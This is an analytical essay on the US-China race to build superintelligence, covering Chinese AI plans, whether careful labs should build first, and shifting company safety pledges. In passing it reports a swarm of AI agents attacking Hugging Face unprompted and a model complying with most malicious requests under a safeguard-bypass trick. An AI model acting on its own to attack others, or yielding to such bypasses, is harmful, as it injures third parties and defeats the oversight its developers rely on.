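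It is also unclear whether the leader could do it. Rendall and colleagues report the political scientist James Fearon's argument that countermeasures might protect nuclear forces even against a superintelligence. Arbel and Tokson add that many Chinese nuclear systems are not connected to networks, which makes them hard to disrupt with a cyberattack. Rendall and colleagues reply that people guessing what a superintelligence could do to a nuclear deterrent may be like gorillas pondering how humans might defeat them. Their reply is a fair reason to doubt both Fearon's reassurance and anyone who is sure that the first country to build a superintelligence would prevail.

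### Four objections and the replies to them

Critics most often object that AI has no finish line. In *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, published on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander asked who had won the electricity race, the car race or the computer race. Some inventors and founders got rich, but the balance of power between countries hardly changed, and every developed country now has all three technologies. Nuclear weapons were different because a country either had them or didn't, with no slightly worse version in between. Alexander thought AI was more like the stealth bomber, where the country in second place has somewhat worse aircraft. Roggeveen is less sure that nuclear weapons are an exception. He points out that being first with the bomb mattered greatly during the Second World War, but that coming second, third or fourth may have mattered much less in the Cold War.

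The reply is that AI which improved itself fast enough would create a finish line. Alexander accepted this, though he doubted that it would happen while computing power was the main limit on progress. He concluded that losing the race could be a disaster only if AI can become superintelligent overnight, and that winning could then be a disaster too, because nobody would have time to check whether the AI still did what its makers wanted. This conclusion is awkward for people who want to win the race but dismiss the danger, as Andreessen did in 2023.

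A leader's advances also spread to its rivals. Google published the design behind today's language models in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. OpenAI released o1, its first "reasoning" model, in September 2024. It revealed little about how o1 worked, but the release showed that the approach could succeed, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had a comparable model, R1, four months later. Companies can also train a model on the answers of a better one, a method called distillation. Arbel and Tokson cite Anthropic's claim that DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies did this through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. They conclude that an American sprint would speed up China's progress too, especially if China also used espionage.

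The evidence for leakage is good, but it does not quite show that a lead is worthless. OpenAI must have had its method working for some time before it released o1, so four months understates how far behind DeepSeek was. A company that feared copying could keep its best systems for its own use, although it would lose sales and would still have to worry about spies. Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that the leaders in stealth aircraft and in extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process for making the most advanced chips, have stayed ahead for decades. They say this is because outsiders cannot easily copy the factories, capital and manufacturing skill involved, whereas AI research spreads through papers, products and people who change jobs. But frontier AI also depends on advanced chips, which are hard to copy, so a leader with far more computing power might stay ahead even of rivals who knew all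 its methods.

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries have risen more by spreading general-purpose technologies through their economies, which requires many people with the right skills, than by inventing them first. Wang comes to a similar view from watching China. He would rather the United States "win the AI future" than win a race, and he thinks winning the future means building more power plants, reviving manufacturing and getting companies and workers to use AI. On this view, a country could build the best model and still fall behind a country that used a slightly worse one in every factory.

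Believers in fast progress have an answer, and Wang heard a version of it at a party in San Francisco, where someone told him not to worry about manufacturing "because AI will solve it for us". Past technologies spread slowly because people had to learn to use them, and a sufficiently capable AI might do much of that work itself, such as designing the factory, training the staff and fixing the faults. But it would still need steel, permits and customers, and Rendall and colleagues note that sceptics expect procurement and production to slow even the most brilliant ideas.

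Colin Kahl, who ran policy at the Pentagon under President Biden, argued in "The Myth of the AI Race" (*Foreign Affairs*, January 2026) that several contests are under way at once. Commercial evidence supports this. Arbel and Tokson observe that users choose models for cost, speed and reliability as well as intelligence, and Chinese companies, short of computing power, have had to become efficient. They also release models that anyone can download, and these have customers abroad, including some American technology companies. The United States could lead in the most capable models while China led in the most widely used ones, in which case there would be no single leader. But a superintelligence that could do nearly everything better than people would help its owner in all the other contests too, so this objection is also much weaker if progress becomes fast enough.

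### Whether self-improvement is supplying a finish line

All four objections are strong if AI improves gradually, but much weaker if it begins to improve itself very quickly. The strong claim therefore depends largely on whether such rapid self-improvement will happen, and the evidence from 2026 is mixed.

The best evidence for it is that AI already does much of the work of building AI. Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, think we are "arguably" seeing the early stages of a self-reinforcing process, because coding agents, AI systems that write and run software largely on their own, now play a crucial role in AI engineering. They cite PostTrainBench, a test from the same year of whether such agents can automate the later stages of training a language model. This is evidence for the first step in the list above and a little for the second, but it does not show that the process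 is self-reinforcing. An engineer whose tools double her output will progress faster, but she will speed up again only if that progress yields still better tools and if writing code was what held her back.

Arbel and Tokson, writing in May 2026, expect AI self-improvement to slow down. They point out that diminishing returns are normal in technology, and that AI is known to follow this pattern, since each equal gain in performance requires multiplying the computing power again. They expect hardware, industrial capacity and electricity to become the limits. Unless self-improvement brings exponential returns, they argue, rivals will catch up soon after their own systems begin it. However, they assume that past trends will continue, and people who expect a rapid take-off think those trends will break once machines do the research.

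So far no company's lead seems to be widening. Arbel and Tokson describe laboratories changing places on the leaderboards every month, and in November 2026 Amodei still thought that American companies were rarely more than a few months apart. If self-improvement were already helping the leader, one would expect its lead to grow, so the companies' closeness is evidence against a decisive lead today. It is only weak evidence about the future, because the companies might stay close until one of them crossed a threshold. A better test would be whether the leading company keeps speeding up without adding computing power, and whether a delay of a few months leaves its rivals further behind each year.

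## The claim that China is racing to the same goal

Even if the first country to build superintelligence would dominate the rest, the national version of the danger-and-race narrative holds only if China is trying to build AGI or superintelligence and would probably handle the result worse than the United States would. These two claims need separate evidence, because neither implies the other.

### What Chinese plans contain

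Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies the risks of frontier AI, disputed the first claim in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes him as writing that the story of the United States and China competing to dominate the world through AI began as "a fiction" and in important ways still is one. In his view, the strong form of the story circulates almost only in the West. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that the idea of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". In a 2025 essay for The Wire China, he and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, called competition between the two countries inevitable for now but denied that the Chinese state has made AGI its target.

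China's published plans mostly support him. The 2017 plan aims to make China a world leader in AI by 2030, which is different from being first to AGI. No consequential national policy document mentioned AGI until March 2026, according to Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026). Yi-Ling Liu, who worked with Ó hÉigeartaigh on a study of the AI industry's lobbying, reports in Transformer that the AI+ Initiative of August 2025, China's most comprehensive AI strategy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. Its purpose is to spread AI through industry, lift the economy and cope with demographic problems. China's economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet.

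China's legislature adopted the 15th Five-Year Plan in March 2026, the year after Ó hÉigeartaigh made his case, so the plan was a good test of it. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), from the newsletter AI Safety in China, closely examines all 30 mentions of AI and finds one novelty, a call for "exploring pathways towards AGI development". It considers the wording deliberately cautious, since it implies neither a deadline nor confidence in any one method. The Chinese phrase translated as "AGI" can also mean "general artificial intelligence" and need not suggest a machine that outperforms people. In the plan, the government also asks for industry-specific models alongside general ones and gives much attention to robots.

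Readers have disagreed about the plan's tone. Caixin's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) found it "remarkably subdued" on AI. But according to MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026), the government promises "extraordinary measures" to help China become a global leader in AI, quantum technology and other fields. Shortly before the plan was adopted, Arcesati, in *China's next five-year bet on AI*, expected Chinese planners to "bet big" on robots and humanoids. All three can be right if Beijing is very ambitious about AI in general but cautious about AGI. Americans who take "world leader in AI" to mean "first to superintelligence" miss this distinction.

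Computing power is better evidence than published plans, which would not reveal a secret programme. A state-led attempt at AGI would have to gather a great many scarce chips in a few places. Liu reports no concerted move to do that, and in 2025 Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke saw no sign of a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Rendall and colleagues add that the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race are still missing. There are small signs to the contrary. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites reports that China has warned its leading AI figures against travelling to the United States, for fear that they would reveal secrets or be detained.

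Spending also supports Ó hÉigeartaigh's case, though less clearly. Liu compares Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer that has raised about $2 billion, with OpenAI, which has received $13 billion from Microsoft alone. But Zhipu is a start-up, and a company such as Alibaba can pay for AI out of its other businesses. The Chinese government has also announced a 1 trillion yuan (roughly $140 billion) investment in AI and robotics. And low spending may reflect what Chinese companies can afford more than what they want. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Liu that betting everything on AGI would make no sense for laboratories with fewer advanced chips and less capital. If she is right, China might show less restraint once its laboratories have more of both.

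### Companies that want AGI

The best evidence against Ó hÉigeartaigh comes from Chinese companies. Liu, who takes his side, acknowledges that the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said they want to pursue AGI. Rendall and colleagues also cite an NBC News report from October 2025 that China was starting to talk about superintelligence. Some prominent Chinese scientists doubt that ever-larger language models will lead to AGI. Zhu Songchun, who leads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, thinks that true AGI must be able to act in the physical world. He disagrees with Silicon Valley about how to reach AGI, but since he directs an institute for general AI, he presumably shares the goal.

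Chinese companies also make very good models. As of 10 March 2026, they had made seven of the 28 most capable language models on one widely used index, according to Caixin. Anthropic estimates that the American lead is "at least several months".

"China is racing" can describe three different situations. In a state race, the government makes reaching AGI first a national goal and concentrates money, chips and people on it. In a company race, firms pursue AGI for their own reasons, mostly with their own money. Fast following means staying close behind the leader by copying what works and making it cheaper, without needing to be first.

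There is little public evidence of a race between states. Companies are racing, but Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke think the American ones are mainly racing each other. There is much stronger evidence that Chinese laboratories are fast followers. USCC's *China Bulletin* (2026), from the congressional commission that had called for an American Manhattan Project, lists Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) among the Chinese laboratories accused of large-scale distillation. The commission's staff note that China's leaders have pressed laboratories to use Chinese hardware but have not pressed them similarly over training methods.

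Fast following still matters to the danger-and-race story, because China could end up with superintelligence without having raced for it. Dan Wang, quoted by the Lowy Institute, thinks that if American laboratories built superintelligence, Chinese ones would probably be well placed to follow closely. He doubts that the United States could keep a monopoly unless its advantage were immediately decisive. This suggests that someone else will build the technology soon after the United States does, but the danger-and-race story depends on the premise that someone will build it even if the United States holds back. In that case, a follower that learned from American models would have less to learn from, though it might carry on alone.

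Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper published in May, makes the fullest case for worrying about China anyway. It describes two futures. In one, the United States tightens chip controls and curbs distillation, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028. In the other, the United States does neither, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. The Chinese government puts them to use across the economy and the armed forces faster than America does, and cheap Chinese AI spreads abroad.

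Anthropic argues in the paper that the Chinese Communist Party wants China to be the leading AI power and could use a system near the frontier for surveillance, repression, hacking and war. It does not claim that Beijing has an AGI programme, and it warns that the word "race" can give a false impression of a finish line. Its concern about how the party could use AI would remain even if Ó hÉigeartaigh were entirely right about Beijing's goals.

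Some of Anthropic's figures suggest that China is following rather than leading. It cites an analysis that Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. Anthropic says Chinese laboratories have kept up through smuggled chips, data centres rented abroad and distillation. In one smuggling case, American prosecutors charged three people with diverting $2.5 billion of servers to China. Anthropic competes with these laboratories and recommends policies that would hurt them. That is a reason to check its claims but not to dismiss them, and several rest on other people's evidence.

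China's military ambitions are real and do not depend on AGI either. According to Janes, the 15th Five-Year Plan prioritises "intelligentised" warfare, which relies on AI, autonomous systems and networks. Paul Triolo, in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* (2025), objected that the companies building China's most advanced models are civilian and have little or no connection with the military. Anthropic replies in effect that the military can buy from these companies, and says the military has already used DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles.

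### Whether China would handle it worse

A government could handle superintelligence badly by using it to oppress people or by losing control of it. There is strong evidence against Beijing on oppression. Security agencies in Xinjiang have used facial recognition, biometric data and the monitoring of communications against the population, and AI could make such surveillance cheaper and more thorough. *China won't win the AI race* mentions fears that the United States could also become oppressive, and Rendall and colleagues warn that an American monopoly could empower a dictator at home. These concerns are about what Washington might do, so they are weaker evidence than Beijing's existing record.

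The comparison on loss of control depends on whether one looks at governments or companies. The Chinese government already requires companies to register algorithms and undergo security assessments. In the 15th Five-Year Plan it promises to strengthen both requirements and calls for monitoring, early warning and emergency response throughout an AI system's life. The premier's annual work report mentioned AI governance for the first time in 2026, and the industry minister said that AI must "remain under the control of people". But the newsletter AI Safety in China points out that the only risks the plan names are data abuse, deepfakes and breaches of privacy, which fall well short of catastrophe. Ministries have worked on a general AI law since 2023, but in 2026 the newsletter reported no sign that one was imminent.

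American policy went in the opposite direction in 2025. Arbel and Tokson recount that President Trump rescinded an order requiring basic safety reporting from AI companies, then told officials to change policies that might inhibit AI development. Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, think his administration has shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would share human aims. On national policy alone, it would be hard to call China the more careless country.

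American companies look better than Chinese ones, however, at least in what they publish. By Anthropic's count, only three of 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results as of 2025, and none had published tests for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers. When the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation used a common trick for getting around safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. Anthropic also cites an independent assessment from April 2026, in which a newer model from Moonshot refused dangerous requests far less often than American models. Chinese laboratories also often let anyone download their models, and users can then remove any safeguards.

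These figures come from a competitor and the American government, but the gaps are too large for bias alone to explain. The figures mostly measure how easily a criminal could misuse today's models. They are much weaker evidence about whether a laboratory could keep control of a superintelligence, which nobody in either country has shown how to do. Much of the American companies' advantage comes from voluntary practices, which competition could weaken. Anthropic itself expects that a close race would push companies in both countries to release models sooner, with fewer precautions.

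### Race talk and racial imagery

Kerry McInerney objects to the American picture of China for a different reason. In *Yellow Techno-Peril*, a 2024 article in *Big Data & Society*, she argues that the language of an AI arms race draws on older racial imagery. Her title refers to the return, in talk about technology, of the "Yellow Peril", the fear among Europeans and Americans that Asian peoples would overrun them. In 2022 and 2023 she used daily Google alerts to find news articles on topics such as competition between China and the United States in AI, then analysed the wording of the relevant ones, which were mostly American.

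She found that journalists often presented the contest as a clash between two irreconcilable civilisations, which made cooperation look hopeless. They also described Chinese competitors as devious and brutal, much as Americans had described the Japanese in the 1980s, when they feared Japan's car industry. Worst of all, in her view, such coverage treats people of Chinese descent in the United States as extensions of the Chinese state. She connects this with the 1982 murder of Vincent Chin, a Chinese American, and with the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme that looked for Chinese spies in American research institutions from 2018 to 2022.

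McInerney shows that the imagery exists but not how common it is. She did not count it, and she chose the articles for a timeline of arms-race rhetoric, where one would expect to find it. One could also reply that it is possible to worry about an authoritarian state without any racial feeling. Anthropic states that it respects the Chinese people and that its concern is with any powerful authoritarian system that has frontier AI. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, by He and Heeks, offers another explanation, attributing the rhetoric largely to officials and commentators who see AI as vital to national security and to a contest of ideologies.

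The reply works for arguments about what the Chinese government has done. Someone who objects to surveillance in Xinjiang could object equally to any other dictatorship that did the same, but someone who calls the Chinese natural copyists could not. But McInerney is analysing patterns of language rather than individuals' beliefs, and a writer with no ill will can still repeat the imagery. Her argument also doesn't settle whether China is racing, since the imagery would be objectionable either way.

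### How the claim could make itself true

Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is bent on racing now, but they warn that it may feel compelled to if the American story of a race takes hold. If an American president declares a race for dominance, Chinese officials who want more money and chips for AGI can quote him. Their colleagues who want safeguards then have to explain why China should be careful when its rival won't be. Even if everyone involved is honest, the cautious officials may lose, Beijing may then speed up, and Americans may cite that as proof that they were right.

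One report suggests that talk of a race has already made it harder to argue for caution in China. Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, was at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan. According to Liu, a Chinese participant at one meeting there said that the plan's first line, about a race for "global dominance", made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for guardrails. This is a single secondhand remark from someone who may have been glad to blame Washington, but it is plausible because the same thing happens in the United States. When Senator Bernie Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists in 2026 to call for cooperation on AI rules, conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials.

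American policy can also weaken these people by isolating them. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke note that the international network of government AI safety institutes left out Chinese institutions, and that the United States put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on a trade blacklist. This leaves Chinese researchers with fewer American colleagues to point to when they want to argue that Americans take safety seriously.

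Triolo fears that if Beijing came to believe American companies were close to building AGI with chips made in Taiwan, it might act against Taiwan in ways it would not otherwise have considered. Ó hÉigeartaigh sees a related danger if leaders disagree about what is at stake. He asks whether mutually assured destruction would have worked if the nuclear powers had held vastly different ideas of how destructive their weapons were.

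So far the race talk has not visibly changed official Chinese policy much. The 15th Five-Year Plan, which the legislature adopted about eight months after the American plan appeared, contains more about AI safety than its predecessor and only one cautious reference to AGI. That reference is new, and so is some of the urgency about self-reliance, but Anthropic notes that China's big chip programmes began years before the American export controls. Clearer signs of a self-fulfilling prophecy would be an order from Beijing to pool the country's scarce chips in one or two laboratories, or a later plan without the safety passages.

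## The claim that a careful developer should get there first

Companies, not governments, build the most capable AI models in both America and China, so even the national version of the story depends partly on whether a careful company makes the world safer by building such models itself. OpenAI and Anthropic have both argued that it does, and both have since changed the promises they made alongside that argument.

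### What a company can do from the frontier

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) explains the company's existence largely by the need to study the strongest models. Anthropic thought the most serious dangers might appear only in systems close to human ability. Some safety methods also work only on large models. One is Constitutional AI, in which a model learns to correct its own answers using written principles. And if large models turned out to be very dangerous, someone would need them to prove it. Anthropic believed that using another company's product would not be enough, because researchers have to retrain models and examine their inner workings.

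OpenAI had made a broader claim in its 2018 charter, that it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to deal with AGI's effects on society, and that "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". It did not say why, but presumably governments and other laboratories pay more attention to a company whose products they use or envy. Amodei adds that a careful company can set norms for its industry, inform the public and lawmakers about the risks, and attract talented people.

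None of these benefits requires a company to be first. Researchers can learn a great deal from the second-best model, and lawmakers can listen to several companies at once. The benefits support staying near the front, a weaker conclusion than "we should build it first". Being first matters much more if the winner gains lasting power.

The research argument has also weakened since 2023. Outside researchers can now download, retrain and examine Chinese models that are not far behind the American ones, so they no longer need to found a company to study a very capable system. Still, few outsiders can afford to train one from scratch, and new dangers may well appear first in the newest models.

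Working at the frontier has also not produced the clear proof of danger that Anthropic hoped for. Anthropic (2026) admits that its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge. It can therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the tests do not show that the risk is high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and stronger models were available by the time such studies finished. It concluded that its uncertainty weakened its case when it asked others to act.

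In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for his new belief that the industry must slow down. One is that AI has sped up its own development. The other is that a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone asking them to. Frontier development did produce evidence of danger in this case, but it did so by causing the harm that safety research is meant to prevent.

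### The race to the top

In his September essay, Amodei called Anthropic's race to the top a "middle way" between leaving AI to authoritarian powers and building it recklessly fast. In November he denied that a race to the top means "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI". He said it means showing that responsible practices are possible and using "market-like forces" to spread them. The denial matters because the idea he rejects is very nearly the danger-and-race story. By his definition, a company could in principle run a race to the top while building slowly.

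A careful developer probably can't build very slowly, because the strategy works best from the lead and, as Amodei concedes, leading also accelerates the field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, takes this as an admission that Anthropic is "racing to superintelligence in order to also race to the top", which leads its rivals to do both as well. That is harsher than anything Amodei wrote. Mowshowitz thinks that even Anthropic's safety standards are "woefully inadequate", so spreading them does little to make up for the lost time. He also points out that, by Amodei's account, a company can raise others' standards from second place.

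How bad this trade-off is depends on what the standards can do. If they would keep a superintelligence under control, getting every company to adopt them could justify a good deal of acceleration. If they only stop today's models from helping criminals, the industry may build a superintelligence sooner and have no way to control it.

Amodei rejects a race between safe and unsafe companies but accepts something like a race between countries, since one of his reasons against a pause is that authoritarian states must not build AI first. The two positions are compatible, because a company other than Anthropic could keep democracies ahead of China. American companies could also slow down together and still keep their lead. But anyone who holds both positions can slow down only as much as that lead allows. And since Chinese laboratories learn from American models, a company that speeds up the field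 may help the states it wants to keep behind.

### Five companies founded to be careful

Founders worried about safety have started at least five frontier laboratories. DeepMind, the first of them, opened in London in 2010, and by 2011 its co-founder Shane Legg was calling AI his number one risk for the century. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were each founded in response to earlier laboratories. In June 2024 Ilya Sutskever, who had left OpenAI the month before, announced Safe Superintelligence, a company that planned to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence.

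Each founder tried a different remedy. OpenAI relied on nonprofit ownership. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a business with a legal duty to consider more than profit, and a separate trust has some power over its board. Musk trusted in a truth-seeking AI, and Sutskever in freedom from commercial pressure. These founders had learned something from the company before, so they were not just repeating the same mistake.

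Not all of the remedies have lasted. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, found that in 2024 OpenAI cut the mission statement in its tax filings to one sentence that did not mention safety. In *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critic of Anthropic alleges that its leaders repeatedly gave early investors and staff the impression that it would release only "second-best" models. The critic says Anthropic then released Claude 3 Opus and later models that it described as advancing the frontier, without clearly acknowledging a change of policy. Such an impression is hard to verify, and the company may never have made a formal promise.

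In *Anthropic*, his notes on the company's 2023 statement, Matuschak identifies incentives as the likely cause. He complains that the company did not discuss them, although its founders, funders and employees would all face "enormous net incentives to accelerate". Safe Superintelligence's plan is the most direct answer to this complaint. But a company with no products cannot show competitors that safety sells, so it gives up much of the influence that is supposed to justify working at the frontier.

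### Promises that depend on rivals

A company that cares more about a safe outcome than about winning should be willing to let a careful rival finish first. OpenAI promised to do this in 2018 because it was worried about a late race to AGI "without time for adequate safety precautions". If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to AGI before it did, OpenAI would stop competing with the project and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

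OpenAI's promise to give way to a careful rival and help it left OpenAI to judge whether the rival was careful enough, and competitors rarely think that of each other. OpenAI's essay *Planning for AGI and beyond* still cited the promise as a way to align the company's incentives with a good outcome. But Altman (2026) left it out of the new list he published in April 2026 in *Our principles*, as Desmarais (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*. Altman expected instead that OpenAI would sometimes need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. This could apply even when no rival deserves help, but it doesn't commit OpenAI to giving way.

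Altman promised in the same document to be transparent about why OpenAI's principles change, but he did not explain the omission or mention the charter. He may have hinted at the reason on his blog that month. According to Desmarais, he compared AGI to a "ring of power" there and wrote that the only solution was for no one to have the ring. Someone who believes that has a reason not to help any single project win, including OpenAI.

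Most of the later promises let a company be less careful when its rivals are careless. The table lists the main ones. Its wording of Anthropic's early exceptions comes from *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund. The RSP, or Responsible Scaling Policy, is Anthropic's set of voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks.

| Company and date | Situation | What the company would do |
|---|---|---|
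| OpenAI, 2018 | A safety-conscious project is close to AGI first | Stop competing and assist it |
| Anthropic, Sept. 2023 | A "clearly bad actor" is about to cause a global catastrophe through reckless development | Possibly loosen its own restrictions |
| Anthropic, Oct. 2024 | Another developer passes a danger threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Possibly lower its own safeguards and urge the US government to act |
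| OpenAI, April 2025 | Another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Possibly adjust its requirements, under stated conditions |
| Anthropic, Feb. 2026 | Anthropic has a clear lead in highly capable AI | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead |
| Anthropic, Feb. 2026 | All competitors with highly capable AI can make that argument | Match or exceed their safety, and delay if necessary |

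OpenAI introduced its 2025 clause in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced changes to its policy on severe risks. Before adjusting its requirements, OpenAI would confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and check that it did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "more protective", presumably than the rival's. The only reason it gave for the clause was the need to respond to "shifts in the frontier landscape".

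The reasoning behind the clause is probably that one company's safeguards achieve little once a criminal can get the same help from an unguarded model. That reasoning is fair for misuse but not for loss of control, because one company's uncontrollable system does not make another company's any safer. Fortune (2025) reported that critics attacked the clause at the time. Competition can also make companies less careful without such a clause. The Decoder noted that the announcement came shortly after reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4.

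### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (May 2025) described the policy as a "public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable. The company removed that pledge in February 2026, arguing in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) that the danger to society depends on all developers together. If one paused while others carried on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, said that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models" (Firstpost).

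The other reasons Anthropic gave in its announcement were that it could not always tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, that American politics had turned against regulation, and that no company could meet the strictest requirements alone. To illustrate the last point, it cited the research organisation RAND, which considers protection against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". Williams and Freund add that the old policy discouraged Anthropic from declaring that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could force a very costly pause.

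With this change, Anthropic wrote the danger-and-race story into its rules. The reasoning holds if a pause would be long, rivals would continue regardless, and the company's influence on them is valuable. Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it described had "not yet arisen". Williams and Freund point out that a pause would have been a credible warning and might have prompted the others to act. They also argue that if only collective action can solve the problem, Anthropic should press harder for regulation.

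Anthropic gave up less than the headlines suggested. A footnote that many readers missed had made its promise conditional since 2023, and the company kept its existing safeguards. The important change is in the starting point. Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic used to start from strong future safeguards and allow itself to weaken them if rivals fell short, whereas it now starts from weaker ones and promises to strengthen them if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, regretted the loss of firm commitments but thought it more honest to drop them openly than to break them quietly later.

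Later events count somewhat against the argument that a company cannot slow down alone. When Anthropic dropped the pledge, Semafor reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single company could slow development without regulators. Yet OpenAI paused some of its training in September 2026, and Anthropic delayed its next model by at least six weeks that November, both without waiting for a law. These limited delays do not show that a company could stop for a year and keep its influence. Anthropic had allowed for such delays in April 2026, when it added a sentence, still present in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), saying that it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases its rules do not cover.

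### What spread between companies

The best evidence for the race to the top is the spread of safety policies like Anthropic's. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, OpenAI followed that December, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have adopted similar frameworks, and they say these frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Anthropic also reports that some companies now use filters similar to its own to guard against biological weapons.

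Anthropic does not deserve all the credit, because governments were asking for such policies too. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish them. But it is easier for governments to ask a company for something that its competitor already does. OpenAI also adopted its framework before the summit, so it seems likely that Anthropic influenced at least OpenAI.

Exceptions may spread in the same way. OpenAI added its clause about careless rivals six months after Anthropic broadened its own, though nobody has shown that OpenAI copied Anthropic. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use Anthropic's 2026 change as an excuse to weaken their commitments.

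A company's refusal can also fail to bind anyone else. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to give the Trump administration unrestricted military use of its AI. Desmarais reports that the government labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and that OpenAI signed a deal with the Department of War on 28 February. Some users then boycotted ChatGPT in favour of Claude, rewarding Anthropic as Amodei's theory predicts, but the government had found another supplier.

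There is also good evidence that safety-minded people have sped up the race. While still at OpenAI, several of Anthropic's founders worked out scaling laws, which show that models improve predictably with size and computing power. They then led the training of GPT-3, which Anthropic calls arguably the first modern large language model. Even safety research can speed up the race. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, Amodei among them, published an early version of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model learns to give the answers that people prefer. OpenAI later used the method to train ChatGPT. Anthropic insists that this work was safety research, but concedes that people still argue over whether it "really" was, because the method also makes models more valuable.

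Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research rather than release it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Google's managers reportedly declared a "code red" within weeks, and Google announced a competing chatbot, Bard, in February 2023. Anthropic also began deploying Claude, explaining that the gap between Claude and publicly available systems had narrowed. Its earlier restraint may have had the real benefit of delaying the rush to release chatbots by some months, but it could not prevent OpenAI, also founded for safety, from starting that rush.

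Companies can also undo safety practices more easily than technical advances. OpenAI and Anthropic have both rewritten their safety policies, but no company can make its rivals forget that a method works. Safety practices are harder to undo once governments write them into law, as California and New York have begun to do. But those laws mostly require developers to publish and follow their own plans for catastrophic risks, and let the companies decide much of what the plans contain.

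## When danger is a reason to race and when it is a reason to stop

Someone could accept all four premises of the danger-and-race story and still reject its conclusion, because the premises don't account for how joining a race can make the technology more dangerous and change what the rival does. Whether building first lowers the risk depends on a few quantities, and simple arithmetic shows which matter most.

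### A worked comparison

The numbers in this example are illustrative. A careful country is deciding whether to race a less careful rival to superintelligence. If it races, it wins with probability 0.7. Catastrophe follows with probability 0.15 if it wins and 0.25 if the rival wins. The total risk of catastrophe if it races is 0.7 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.18.

If the country holds back, the rival builds with probability p. The rival then has less reason to hurry, so the probability of catastrophe if it builds falls from 0.25 to 0.20, and the total risk is 0.20p. Racing carries a risk of 0.18, so it is safer only if p exceeds 0.9. The country should therefore hold back unless it is more than 90% sure that the rival will build anyway, even though it is more likely to win and more careful than the rival.

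People who want to win would object that this counts only catastrophe, when they also fear that the rival will build superintelligence, keep control of it and dominate everyone else. Suppose they consider such a safe victory by the rival 0.3 times as bad as a catastrophe. If the country races, the rival wins safely with probability 0.3 × 0.75, or 0.225, which adds 0.0675 to the expected harm of racing and raises it to 0.2475. If the country holds back, the rival builds with probability p and then succeeds safely 80% of the time, so the expected harm is p × (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.3), or 0.44p. Racing is now better once p exceeds about 0.56.

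The table gives the break-even value of p for other assumptions. In the last column, the careful country drops its precautions once it is racing.

| How bad the rival's safe victory would be | Break-even p if the country stays careful (0.15) | Break-even p if it becomes as careless as its rival (0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| Not bad at all | 0.90 | Racing is never better |
| 0.3 of a catastrophe | 0.56 | 0.72 |
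| As bad as a catastrophe | 0.41 | 0.48 |

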